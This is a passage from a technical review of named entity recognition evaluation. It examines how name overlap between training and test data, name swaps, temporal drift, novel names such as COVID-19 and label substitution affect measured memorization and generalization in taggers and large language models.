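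Even if the inference is correct, train-test overlap is not the direct cause, because the model never sees the test set during training. Repeated names within the training set can affect what the model learns, and replacing names with one-off strings removes that repetition as well as the overlap. Splitting the data so that no name appears in both sets would not help much here, because the training set could still repeat the same names hundreds of times.

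### From random strings to real names

*Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons against replacing names with random strings. First, in many sentences the name is the only clue to the entity's type. In "James won the league", for example, a random string in place of "James" could be a person or a team. Second, random strings produce word sequences unlike anything in the model's pretraining text.

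Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, measured how well systems label entities from the name alone and from the context alone. On CoNLL-2003, BERT reached an F1 of 80.3 with only the word it had to label, 51.6 with only the context, and 92.5 with both. They then showed people sentences that another tagger had got wrong from context alone, with the names removed. In most cases, the people could not tell the entity type either.

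Some of the loss with random strings must therefore come from sentences that do not contain the answer, and the number of such sentences depends on the corpus. On news articles from the Message Understanding Conference, BERT scored 76.5 with only the word and 73.5 with only the context, so the context was almost as informative as the word itself.

Real names also contain clues of their own, so a model that neglects context may still recognize a new person from a common first name or a new street from the word "street". Any harm from repeated names would then be smaller than with random strings, where context is the only way to find an unseen mention. The experiment does not include a version with realistic names but no overlap, for example one that gives every occurrence a different real name of the same type.

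In another test, Lin and colleagues kept all the training sentences but filled the mentions from a smaller set of real names. F1 rose steadily as they allowed more names. When they instead kept all the names and varied the number of different sentences, F1 for people, organizations and geopolitical entities hardly improved beyond 30% of the sentences. They conclude that a model needs fewer examples to learn contexts than to learn what names look like. But a larger set of training names also covers more of the test names, so some of the gain from adding names may come from overlap.

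### Varying the overlap between real names

Babl and colleagues varied the overlap directly. In each of five datasets, they separated the training samples that share at least one name with the test set from those that share none. They then drew new training sets from the two groups, raising the share of overlapping samples from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Five random draws at each of the 11 levels gave 55 training sets of equal size per dataset. They did not change the test set.

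They trained the three systems from their main comparison, ITER, ASP and DiffusionNER, on every training set. That makes 3 × 5 × 55 = 825 models, which matches the number they report. But ASP did not train successfully on the biomedical dataset GENIA, so only 770 of the models may be usable.

| Score | All systems | ITER | ASP | DiffusionNER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation in F1 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
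| F1 on seen names | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| F1 on unseen names | 0.18 | not significant | not significant | 0.26 |
| F1 on all names | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

*Correlation of each score with the share of overlapping training samples, from Babl and colleagues.*

These correlations measure how consistently a score rises with overlap, but not by how many points. Every dataset has the same number of training sets at each overlap level, so differences between the datasets cannot create a correlation, but they do add variation that makes the correlations weaker than they would be within one dataset.

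Inflation rises with overlap partly because more of the test names then appear in the training data. The rise in F1 on these seen names is more informative because it suggests that systems recognize a seen name better when more training samples contain it, as one would expect if they memorize names.

If overlap discouraged learning from context, F1 on unseen names should fall as overlap rises. The correlation of 0.18 does not show such a fall, and two of the three systems show no significant relationship. But several features of the experiment could hide a harmful effect or create the appearance of one.

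Babl and colleagues acknowledge that samples with more names are more likely to share a name with the test set, so training sets with more overlap also contain more labeled names. The extra names could raise F1 on unseen names and offset some of the harm from overlap. DiffusionNER, the only system with a significant correlation, is also the one they say struggled when the training set had few names. They add that the number of names per type stays mostly the same across overlap levels, so it is unclear how much this matters.

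Their F1 on unseen names also uses precision computed over the whole test set. If overlap makes a system more precise on seen names, its F1 on unseen names also rises, even if it finds no more of them. Recall on unseen names doesn't have this problem, but they report correlations only for F1.

Raising the overlap also changes which names are unseen. With no overlap, every test name is unseen, including the most common ones. As overlap rises, common names become seen, leaving rarer and probably harder names in the unseen group. F1 on this group could therefore fall even if the system recognized any particular new name just as well.

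The experiment thus does not support Lin and colleagues' inference, but it cannot rule out a modest effect. It also does not control how often names repeat within the training set, so a training set with no overlap with the test set may still contain one politician's name fifty times.

A better test of the inference would keep the training sentences and the number of mentions fixed and vary only how often each name repeats. The mentions of people might draw on 100 real names in one version and 5,000 in another, with none of the test names in either list. The model would also learn more about what names look like from the larger list, so the test would need some names whose form gives no clue to their type, in sentences where a human reader can work out the type from context.

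Measuring the benefit of overlap itself would need a different design. Researchers could insert a random half of the test names into the training sentences, then repeat the experiment with the other half. Each name would be seen in one run and unseen in the other, in the same test sentences, so differences in difficulty would cancel out.

### Swapping the names in test sentences

Another approach is to keep the trained model unchanged and replace only the names in the test set with other real names. Any change in the score must then come from the new names or from how well they fit the sentences.

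Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a single name, using its full, first or last form to match the original. They repeated this with 20 names for each of the 15 most populous countries and averaged the results. For the United States, they also used a second list of harder names, including Native American and African American names, and names that could also be places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

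| Names of people in the test set | BERT, recall | BERT, F1 | GloVe tagger, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| United States, common | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| India | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| Nigeria | 90.2 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| United States, difficult | 88.5 | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Indonesia | 85.8 | 92.0 | 88.7 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 89.8 | 84.2 |

*Scores for people in CoNLL-2003, from Agarwal and colleagues. They count individual words instead of whole names, so they are not comparable with the usual F1. The GloVe tagger uses fixed word representations.*

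The sentences are the same in every row, yet BERT's F1 varies by more than nine points. Almost all the variation is in recall, so BERT misses unfamiliar names more often but does not label many more ordinary words as names. F1 for an individual name can be much lower than the average for its country. The GloVe tagger's F1 was 37.9 with the Vietnamese name "My On" and 37.8 with "Trinity Washington", compared with 98.4 for "Chris Collins".

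Scores rose when the original names were replaced with common American, Russian, Indian or Mexican ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the results depend on which names appeared in a system's pretraining and training data. They do not separate the effects of the two, or report which of the new names occur in the training labels. The name "My On" may also be hard because it consists of two common English words.

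They also replaced people, places and organizations together. To keep the sentences plausible, they replaced each organization with another of the same type, such as a bank, newspaper or sports team. BERT's F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. The GloVe tagger's fell much further, from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6. The GloVe tagger labeled the Vietnamese newspaper Tien Phong as a person even though the words "the Italian newspaper" came directly before it.

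### Harder names in RockNER

In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) made a larger and harsher test from OntoNotes. They linked each test name to Wikidata, an open database of entities, and replaced the name with another from the same narrow class. For example, Beijing could become Bari, since Wikidata lists both as big cities. For people's names, they combined first, middle and last names at random. In a separate test, they used BERT to replace some of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs around the names.

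| Model | Original | New names | New context words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Neural tagger without pretraining | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |

*F1 on the OntoNotes test set and its altered versions, from *RockNER*. Three of the six models.*

RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, loses 29 points with new names but only 5 with new context words. Lin, Gao and colleagues conclude that models tend to memorize the patterns of names instead of reasoning from context.

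The 29-point drop is not a fair estimate of the effect of unfamiliar names, because the replacement names were also selected for difficulty. According to a footnote, the researchers ran the tested models on each candidate name by itself and kept only names that the models got wrong. Some replacements were also longer or more awkward than the originals. In one sentence, "New Year holiday" became "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State holiday".

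The comparison between names and context is also uneven. The study replaced 93% of the names but only about two context words per sentence on average, so most of the original context remained. It selected the context changes for difficulty too, by choosing sentences that lowered the weakest model's score.

Pretraining did help with difficult new names in this test. BERT and RoBERTa lost about 30 points, while the tagger without pretraining lost 44. Lin, Gao and colleagues got a small further gain by adding training examples in which random letters replaced those of the names. RoBERTa's F1 on the new names rose from 63.4 to 66.3, and its score on the original test set stayed about the same.

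### Name swaps with recent models

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, included name swaps among 17 kinds of small changes to test sentences. They took sentences from Few-NERD, a Wikipedia dataset, and used GPT-4o to replace names with ones from regions that are probably rare in training text, such as Oceania and Central Asia. After human annotators checked the results, about 100 sentences remained for each kind of change. They tested three fine-tuned models and five large language models that received only instructions.

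Name swaps changed the results more than any other kind of edit. The average change in a sentence's F1 was 25 to 29 points for the fine-tuned models and 22 to 28 for the large language models, with GPT-5 at 22.0. These figures average the size of the change, whether F1 rose or fell. Otmakhova and colleagues found that in most cases the new names were easier to recognize than the old ones.

The large language models were not trained on Few-NERD's labels for this task, yet they were almost as sensitive to the swaps as the fine-tuned models. The test used only about 100 sentences, so the small difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Much of the sensitivity therefore seems to come from the names themselves or from pretraining, rather than from overlap with labeled training data. Name swaps are a useful test of whether a system treats different names equally, but a poor measure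 of memorization from a benchmark's training set.

### Familiar names with an unusual type

Ghaddar and colleagues tested whether familiarity with a name can cause errors, which it would not do if familiar names scored higher only because they were easier. They collected 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which a single-word name has a different type from its usual one and nearby text gives clear evidence of that type. In one of these sentences, "Obama" is a city in Japan. For comparison, they collected 5,192 sentences in which the same names have their usual type.

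A large BERT model trained on CoNLL-2003 had an F1 of 98.5 on sentences where names had their usual types, but only 75.6 on sentences where the same names had unusual types. A tagger that uses Flair representations fell from 99.6 to 27.6, although the two systems were almost equal on the CoNLL-2003 test set, at 92.9 and 93.0. Rare names cannot explain these drops, because both sets of sentences use the same names, and boundary errors cannot explain them either, because the systems found the boundaries of names with unusual types more than 99% of the time. The systems often labeled a name with its usual type even when the sentence indicated another.

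The size of the drop partly reflects how Ghaddar and colleagues chose the sentences. They kept an unusual example only if an older tagger had mislabeled it with high confidence. A system can also learn to associate "Obama" with people during pretraining, so these errors do not show that it memorized the labels in CoNLL-2003.

Ghaddar and colleagues then trained BERT in ways that made names less reliable as clues, for example by hiding some of them. F1 on the unusual types rose from 75.6 to 89.7, while the score on the CoNLL-2003 test set remained 92.8. This supports part of Lin and colleagues' reasoning, that a model learns to use context more when it can rely less on names. It does not show that repeated names in particular cause models to underuse context.

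The Sanskrit benchmark *Padārtha* provides evidence more closely tied to a system's own training labels. Its test set has 1,227 mentions whose correct label differs from the usual label for their surface form. Fine-tuned models gave a wrong label to 27.4% to 32.6% of these mentions, at least as many as they labeled correctly. *Padārtha* attributes these errors to the models' tendency to assign a name its usual label. Memorization would produce this kind of error, but some sentences may also give too little context to identify the less common meaning.

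## Tests on other corpora, later texts and newly named diseases

When a system is tested on another corpus or on later text, fewer of the names have usually appeared in its training data, and its score normally falls. Annotation rules, subject matter and writing style also change, so the reduced overlap may explain only part of the fall.

### From one biomedical corpus to another

Galea, Laponogov and Veselkov (2018), in *Exploiting and assessing multi-source data for supervised biomedical named entity recognition*, collected 75 biomedical corpora and used some of them to train Stanford NER, an older statistical tagger. They set aside a fifth of each corpus for testing. They then trained the tagger on several corpora together, once with the target corpus and once without it.

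| Test corpus | Type of name | F1, target corpus in training | F1, target corpus left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETH | Genes and proteins | 64 | 63 |
| miRTex | Genes and proteins | 84 | 76 |
| SETH | Genetic variants | 86 | 67 |
| tmVar | Genetic variants | Over 80 | Over 80 |

*From Galea and colleagues.*

Leaving out the target corpus lowered the score by 19 points in one case and did not change it in another. A tagger trained only on tmVar scored about 50 on tmVar's test set, so the other corpora were more useful than tmVar's own training data. Many mutation names in SETH and tmVar follow a standard notation, which a tagger can learn from any corpus that uses it. SETH also labels mutations described in ordinary words, which are harder to learn from other corpora.

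Sänger, Garda and colleagues (2024), in *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition*, tested tools as a user would install them. From 28 candidates, they chose five that both recognize names and link them to identifiers, including their own HunFlair2. They tested these five on three corpora that none had been trained on. A prediction counted as correct only if it had the right identifier and the right span, give or take one character.

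| Type of name | Test corpus | HunFlair2 | PubTator Central | BERN2 | SciSpacy | bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | MedMentions | 54.1 | 32.1 | 43.4 | 36.3 | 42.6 |
| Diseases | MedMentions | 59.4 | 42.0 | 48.5 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| Genes | tmVar | 76.8 | 86.0 | 44.0 | – | 0.5 |
| Species | BioID (figure captions) | 49.7 | 58.9 | 14.4 | 37.1 | 10.4 |

*F1 for recognition and linking together, from Sänger and colleagues. SciSpacy does not link genes.*

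The published scores of these tools are much higher, but they are for linking alone, with the correct spans supplied, so the difference from the table overstates the drop. BERN2's developers reported 93.9% accuracy on the diseases in BC5CDR, and PubTator Central's developers reported 80.7 on NCBI-disease.

### How much of the drop comes from lost overlap

If the new names are no harder than the unseen names in the benchmark, losing the overlap can by itself lower a system's recall by at most the amount the overlap had inflated it. For BioBERT and BERT, that amount is 8 to 18 points on the two disease test sets.

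Drops between corpora are often larger. Sänger and colleagues cite a study by Giorgi and Bader in which neural taggers lost an average of 31.16% in F1 on a different corpus. Even if that figure is relative, a tagger that scored 85 would lose about 26 points. The comparison is rough because those taggers predate BERT and their original scores may have been more inflated, but it suggests that causes other than overlap matter too.

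Sänger and colleagues measured concept overlap for HunFlair2. Its training corpora lacked 30% of the distinct genes in tmVar and 64% of the distinct diseases in MedMentions. HunFlair2 also did better on the genes, as one would expect if familiar concepts are easier. However, this compares only two entity types, which differ in many other ways.

The share of training concepts that recur in the test corpus is 8% for genes and 49% for diseases, which seems to contradict the first measure. Together, the two measures imply roughly 6,000 distinct genes in the training corpora but only about 1,200 diseases. The small test corpus could not contain most of those genes, so the 8% mainly reflects the size of the training data, much as Jaccard overlap does.

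Annotation rules can lower a score even when a system finds the right name. BERN2 often marked "AKT-1 gene" where the annotators had marked only "AKT-1". BERN2's average F1 for recognition alone was 57.0 with strict boundaries and 73.7 when a longer or shorter version of the correct span also counted. An older comparison, *A realistic assessment of methods for extracting gene/protein interactions from free text*, reports a similar gap for the gene tagger BANNER, whose F1 on four unfamiliar corpora averaged 61.4 with strict matching and 83.9 with looser matching.

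Linking adds further differences of this kind. Half of the species mentions in BioID refer to the house mouse. BERN2 linked "mouse" to an entry for unspecified mice and bent linked it to the mouse genus, which largely explains their very low scores. On genes, bent scored 0.5 because it tended to choose entries for species other than humans. It linked every "BRCA1" to the capuchin monkey's version of the gene, although 96% of gene mentions in tmVar are human.

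A change of subject can also make a test easier. PubTator Central scored 72.7 on NLM-Gene, where only 48% of the genes are human, and 86.0 on tmVar. tmVar involves fewer species, so PubTator Central had less chance of picking the wrong species' version of a gene.

A low score on another corpus is therefore poor evidence of memorization by itself. Leaman and colleagues argue that without a description of both the corpus and the texts a system will process, it is hard to distinguish leakage, quirks of the corpus or a mismatch in subject from failures to generalize. A better test would use text from a different period but keep the same source and annotation rules.

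### News from 1996 and 2020

Liu and Ritter (2022) built such a test in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* Nearly all the articles in the CoNLL-2003 test set date from December 5–7, 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same three days in 2020 and randomly sampled enough to match the length of the old test set.

They labeled the new articles by the old rules. To check their consistency, they mixed in articles from the 1996 test set and relabeled them. Their labels agreed with the originals at an F1 of 95.5, so differences in annotation are probably small.

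They then trained more than 20 models on the original CoNLL-2003 training set and scored them on both test sets.

| Model | F1, 1996 | F1, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF with GloVe | 91.0 | 72.6 | −18.4 |
| Stanford NER | 88.3 | 76.6 | −11.7 |
| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF with GloVe | 90.3 | 84.4 | −5.9 |
| ELMo | 92.4 | 87.1 | −5.3 |
| Flair | 92.5 | 87.3 | −5.2 |
| BERT, large | 91.8 | 89.9 | −1.8 |
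| RoBERTa, large | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 92.6 | 93.2 | +0.6 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.0 |

*Selected models, from Liu and Ritter. They report relative changes, so their figure for the first row is −20.25%.*

The older taggers and those with fixed word representations lost the most. Models based on RoBERTa mostly held steady or improved, even though they were trained on labeled examples 24 years older than the test articles. Within most model families, larger versions held up better. The base version of BERT lost 3.7 points, twice as much as the large one.

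### Reuse of the test set or the passage of time

Liu and Ritter considered two explanations for the drops. Researchers had been choosing methods by their scores on the same test set for almost 20 years, so some of the progress might apply only to that set. Alternatively, the models might have become outdated as names and topics changed.

They found little sign that progress had been specific to the old test set. Across the models, a gain of one point on that set brought an average gain of 2.7 points on the 2020 set, when overfitting to the old set would have made the gain less than one point.

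Liu and Ritter also redrew the training, development and test sets at random from the 1996 articles. Models that had overfitted to the old test set should have done worse on the new one, but 15 of 17 did better. This result doesn't rule out overfitting, because the redraw could also have raised scores by increasing overlap. The original training articles are from August and the test articles from December, whereas a random redraw mixes the months and can put reports of the same events in both the training and test sets. Liu and Ritter also tried only one redraw, which they acknowledge may have been an easy one.

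They mostly blame the time gap between the pretraining text and the test articles. To test this, they pretrained ELMo and Flair again on news from 2016–2019 instead of 2007–2011. ELMo's F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8 and Flair's from 87.3 to 88.5, while both models' scores on the 1996 articles fell slightly.

The evidence for RoBERTa is weaker. Liu and Ritter pretrained 13 versions of it further, each on news from a different year between 2007 and 2019. More recent news tended to help, with a correlation of 0.55 between the year and the relative change in F1, but all 13 versions scored between 92.7 and 93.3 on the 2020 articles. The base model had already learned from recent text, so the extra news could make little difference.

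The two GloVe taggers in the table both used word representations from 2014, so dates also cannot explain why one lost 18.4 points and the other 5.9. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) replaced the old GloVe representations with new ones from 2024, which include an entry for "covid" that the old set lacks. With 50 numbers per word, the update raised F1 on Liu and Ritter's 2020 articles from 81.6 to 83.6. With 100, 200 or 300 numbers, it changed F1 by less than a point in either direction.

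That is a weak test of newer pretraining text, because about three quarters of the training text for these 2024 word vectors was newswire from 1994–2010. Still, having vectors for the new words did not close the gap. With 300-dimensional vectors, taggers scored 6 to 7 points lower on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 ones, whichever set they used.

Newer labeled data may help more. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) examined named entity recognition over several years of tweets. A GloVe tagger got worse on later years and a RoBERTa tagger got better, but neither trend was statistically significant. Retraining on labels from closer to the test year significantly improved performance. Newer labels contain more of the current names, but they also cover more of the current topics.

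### Whether the 2020 results contradict memorization

RoBERTa's results suggest that high scores don't come mostly from memorizing names in the training set, since a tagger that depended mainly on names from 1996 should have done worse on news from 2020.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 2020 mentions also appear in the training data, which Liu and Ritter do not report. The CoNLL-2003 training names cover 42% of the mentions in OntoNotes, so they probably cover a good part of those in the 2020 articles too.

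Even a large loss of overlap would lower a strong model's score only slightly. Given BERT's recall on seen and unseen mentions in Tu and Lignos's tests, a fall in coverage from 52% to 30% would lower its overall recall by 1.9 points, about as much as the large version of BERT lost in F1. RoBERTa could therefore have lost a little from unseen names and still improved by half a point if the new articles were slightly easier in other ways.

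The 2020 texts may have been easier for models that use context. Sports results, betting odds and similar tables make up 31% of the articles in the 1996 test set and contain more than half of its people and organizations. The average sentence has 12.7 words in the 1996 set and 23.6 in the 2020 set. Liu and Ritter report that removing the tables did not affect their results, which makes this explanation less likely.

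Lost overlap alone cannot explain the largest drops. Augenstein and colleagues found that Stanford NER had an F1 of 82.7 on unseen names in the 1996 test set, but it scored only 76.6 on all names in the 2020 articles. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first omits the miscellaneous class and some false positives. Even so, the new names or their contexts were probably harder for this tagger than the unseen names in the 1996 set.

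The models' F1 scores also vary more on the 2020 articles, ranging from 72.6 to 95.3, compared with 87.1 to 94.3 on the 1996 articles. The recall formula predicts this wider range if the newer set has fewer seen names.

### The COVID-19 test

Kim and Kang tested models on "COVID-19", a name coined in early 2020 and therefore absent from earlier corpora. They sampled 5,000 sentences containing the name from PubMed abstracts up to March 2021 and labeled all 5,237 occurrences as diseases. They counted any predicted span that contained the name as correct.

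| Model | Trained on NCBI-disease | Trained on BC5CDR diseases |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 45.7 | 3.4 |
| PubMedBERT | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| BERT | 18.7 | 0.8 |
| BlueBERT | 13.8 | 0.8 |

*Share of "COVID-19" mentions found, in percent, from Kim and Kang.*

BioBERT did best but still missed more than half of the "COVID-19" mentions after training on NCBI-disease, and nearly all of them after training on BC5CDR. On the ordinary test sets, its recall on diseases with new concepts was 84.1% and 73.7%, respectively. The sentences often contained strong clues that "COVID-19" was a disease, such as "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia". Even after training on MedMentions, which has several times as many disease mentions as the other two corpora, BioBERT found only 12.7% of the "COVID-19" mentions.

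Kim and Kang suspected that the form of the name caused the problem, because few diseases have names made of capital letters, a hyphen and a number. They tested this by changing the name in the test sentences, the names in the training set, or the way the program splits words.

| Change | Trained on NCBI-disease | Trained on BC5CDR diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 3.4 |
| "COVID-19" becomes "COVID" in the test sentences | 85.8 | 55.1 |
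| One training abbreviation becomes a name like "IST-5" | 51.0 | 14.8 |
| Ten training abbreviations become such names | 56.6 | 27.6 |
| The program keeps "COVID-19" as one word | 54.1 | 15.4 |
| "EA-2" becomes "EA" in the training set | 11.2 | – |

*Share of mentions that BioBERT found, in percent, from Kim and Kang.*

The change from "COVID-19" to "COVID" is the most informative. Both names are equally new to the training labels and the sentences are otherwise the same, yet BioBERT's recall was 40 percentage points higher with "COVID" in one case and 52 points higher in the other. Novelty alone cannot explain that difference. Novelty still matters, since BioBERT missed 14% and 45% of the mentions even with the easier name, compared with 5% to 7% of seen mentions in the benchmarks.

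Part of the improvement comes from how BioBERT splits the name. It normally breaks "COVID-19" into "COVID", "-" and "19". Keeping the name whole raised recall by 8 and 12 points, much less than shortening it did.

The NCBI-disease training set includes the disease name "EA-2", which has the same pattern as "COVID-19". BC5CDR has no disease name like it. When Kim and Kang removed the "-2" from this one name, BioBERT's recall on "COVID-19" fell by 34.5 points. They suggest two other reasons for the difference between the corpora: NCBI-disease has several times as many disease abbreviations, and BC5CDR has many chemical codes such as "MK-486", which can train a model not to label this pattern as a disease.

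"COVID-19" appears in neither training set, so counting seen and unseen names would not reveal this difference. Many unseen names in a benchmark resemble names in its training set, which can also raise scores. Recall on these names can be a poor guide to recall on a new name with an unusual form.

Older names can also be hard to recognize. Kim and Kang collected eight rare diseases whose names BioBERT had missed even in a sentence that described the disease. In PubMed abstracts, BioBERT found 1.0% of the mentions of "47, XXY", 29.0% of "PMM2-CDG" and 71.1% of "precocious puberty". These figures are not typical of rare diseases, because Kim and Kang selected names that the model had already missed.

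All 5,237 mentions in the main test are the string "COVID-19", so the test shows how models handle one awkward name. Its size does not make it representative of new diseases. Repeating it with current models would not test how they handle a new name, because "COVID-19" appears many times in their pretraining data.

### Names coined after a model's training

A modern version of the test would need names that first appeared after a model's training data ends. Few such tests exist for named entity recognition, and the closest recent work measures other tasks.

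*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tested how well language models extract details such as titles and sources from documents. Of its 60 news and media documents, 27 were published after the models' training data ended, and no model was less accurate on these. The later documents were mostly uniform articles from major outlets, which probably made them easier. Almost all the names in a new article can also be ones that appeared in the training data, so a later publication date alone does not make an article a test of new names.

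A model may not recognize a name even if the name was in use before the model's training cutoff. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) examined which people language models can identify and found that appearing in the training text was necessary but far from sufficient. In a comparison of names from before and after a cutoff, the earlier group would therefore mix well-known names with ones the model has barely learned.

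New words do cause problems in other tasks. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) collected words that emerged in 2020–2023 and found that adding one to a sentence lowered the quality of machine translation by an average of 43% in human ratings. Unlike translation, though, named entity recognition requires only a word's boundaries and type, not its meaning.

Invented names avoid the problem of dates. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined made-up beginnings with real drug endings to create names such as "dimicillin", whose ending suggests an antibiotic like ampicillin. They asked ten language models what these drugs were or whether they worked for a condition. The models accepted names with real endings more readily than names with made-up endings, such as "dimiglimto", and often described the drugs as members of the class their endings suggested.

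This shows that recent models also infer a lot from the form of a name, although it is not a recognition test. However, when Mo and colleagues tested two of the smaller models on each ending combined with ten different beginnings, few endings produced the same response every time.

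## Large language models and zero-shot recognition

In zero-shot recognition, a large language model finds names from an instruction alone. In few-shot recognition, the prompt also includes a few worked examples. Neither method trains the model on the benchmark's training set, but the model's earlier training data may have included the names, the entity types or even the test set.

### Three meanings of "seen"

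For a large language model, "seen" can refer to:

- Labeled names: the name has a label in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003 has seen "Germany" labeled as a location. Anyone who has the data can count these names exactly, as Leaman and colleagues did for biomedical corpora.
- Entity types: the model has trained on the same type of name in other texts. Developers might train a model to find musicians in web pages, then test it on musicians in Wikipedia. Identical type names are easy to count if the fine-tuning data are public, but pairs such as "corporation" and "organization" require a measure of similarity in meaning.
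- Test text: the test set itself was in the pretraining text. Copies of CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes have been on public websites, although their licenses prohibit it. Researchers can search for a test set directly only if the developers release the pretraining text.

In this section, "seen mention" and "unseen mention" still refer only to labeled names. A prompted model may have been given no labeled names even though its pretraining data included the whole test set.

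### Replacing the labels with symbols

In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) asked whether large models recognize names or merely recall memorized pairs of name and label. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to copy out each sentence and mark the names in it.

| System | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | ACE 2005 | GENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
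| Eight large models, average | 93.59 | 90.23 | 86.72 | 78.98 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 93.85 | 91.28 | 87.51 | 79.18 |
| BERT-MRC, an earlier system based on BERT | 93.04 | 91.11 | 86.88 | 83.75 |

*F1 after fine-tuning, from Zhan and colleagues.*

They also tested the models on CoNLL-2003 and on CleanCoNLL, a version with corrected labels, by giving them five examples in the prompt without fine-tuning. They describe the five-shot scores as moderate and plot them, but don't list the values. A model that had memorized the test labels during pretraining might need only a few examples to come close to its fine-tuned score, so the moderate scores are some evidence that the models were not recalling the test set wholesale.

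In their main test of memorization, Zhan and colleagues replaced the four CoNLL-2003 labels with the letters A to D in both the training and test data. In one variant, the instruction explained what each letter meant. In the other, the models had to work it out from the training examples. An earlier version of the paper gives detailed results for eight Llama and Qwen models:

| Model | Normal labels | Letters, explained | Letters only |
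|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 93.83 | 93.70 | 93.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 93.59 | 93.19 | 93.10 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 91.24 | 90.51 | 91.36 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 88.87 | 87.70 | 87.76 |
| Average of all eight | 91.28 | 90.66 | 90.86 |

*F1 on CoNLL-2003 after fine-tuning, from Zhan and colleagues.*

In the current version, the average changes on CoNLL-2003 and CleanCoNLL are even smaller, between −0.17 and +0.02 points. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely strongly on memorized name-label pairs.

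The test cannot support that conclusion, because a system that only memorizes would pass it. The models learned the letters from the full training set, where "Germany" is labeled C as reliably as it was originally labeled a location. The original CoNLL-2003 lookup baseline, which can only recall training names, would have the same F1 of 59.6 with either set of labels. Even a model that had memorized the labeled test set could learn which letter replaces each of the four labels.

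The results show that the models don't depend on the usual wording of the labels, but they don't measure the effect of names shared with the fine-tuning data. Taillé and colleagues counted 52% of the CoNLL-2003 test mentions as seen, and all of these remain seen when the labels are changed.

Some errors suggest that associations with particular names do matter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model assigned the wrong entity type in 38.2% of its errors, compared with 29.0% for BERT-MRC. In the phrase "Permian cash prices", for example, Llama labeled "Permian" as a location, although the annotation rules put it in the miscellaneous class. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate the word with a region during pretraining. They also attribute Llama's recognition of "Marcello Cuttitta", a name that BERT-MRC misses, to pretraining. Each explanation covers only a single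 example.

### Seen and unseen names in Sanskrit

The Sanskrit benchmark *Padārtha* is a more direct test, because Sarkar and colleagues report recall separately for seen and unseen names. They tested some models after fine-tuning and others with only a prompt and five examples, which a program chose for their similarity to each verse.

| Model | Seen, 5 types | Unseen, 5 types | Seen, 18 types | Unseen, 18 types |
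|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 | 75.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion), fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 | 68.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), prompted | 30.4 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion), prompted | 59.3 | 26.5 | 46.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3 | 67.2 | 76.4 | 55.6 |

*Recall in percent, from Sarkar and colleagues. MuRIL is an encoder pretrained on Indian languages.*

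With five entity types, Gemini's recall is 19 points higher on seen names than on unseen ones, compared with 50 to 57 points for the fine-tuned models in the table. Its overall recall is 76.7%, and its inflation is 9.5 points, compared with 28.3 points for the fine-tuned Qwen model.

The two results for Gemma 4 compare the prompted and fine-tuned model on the same test mentions. With five entity types, fine-tuning raised recall by 17.7 points on seen names but by only 0.7 on unseen names. With 18 types, the gains were 21.9 and 2.7 points. Both versions were tested on the same seen names, so the lower difficulty of those names cannot explain why fine-tuning helped so much more on them. This is good evidence that the model memorized names from its training labels. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted model first found the names and then classified them in a separate step, while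 the fine-tuned model did both at once.

Fine-tuning helped Qwen on unseen names too, by 7.3 points with five entity types and 15.9 with 18. The prompted model did so badly on both seen and unseen names that it could gain from learning the task itself. With five types, its gap between the two groups was only 12.6 points, which shows that a narrow gap does not always mean a model generalizes well.

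A prompted model's gap may be smaller because it has not trained on labels that favor some names over others. But several other things could contribute to Gemini's result:

- Gemini may know the unseen names from pretraining. The *Mahābhārata* is publicly available, and Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that some exposure is possible, although their types differ from those in existing annotations.
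- Gemini marks more names. Its precision with five types is 66.3%, compared with 79.4% for the fine-tuned Qwen model, and more guesses raise recall on both groups.
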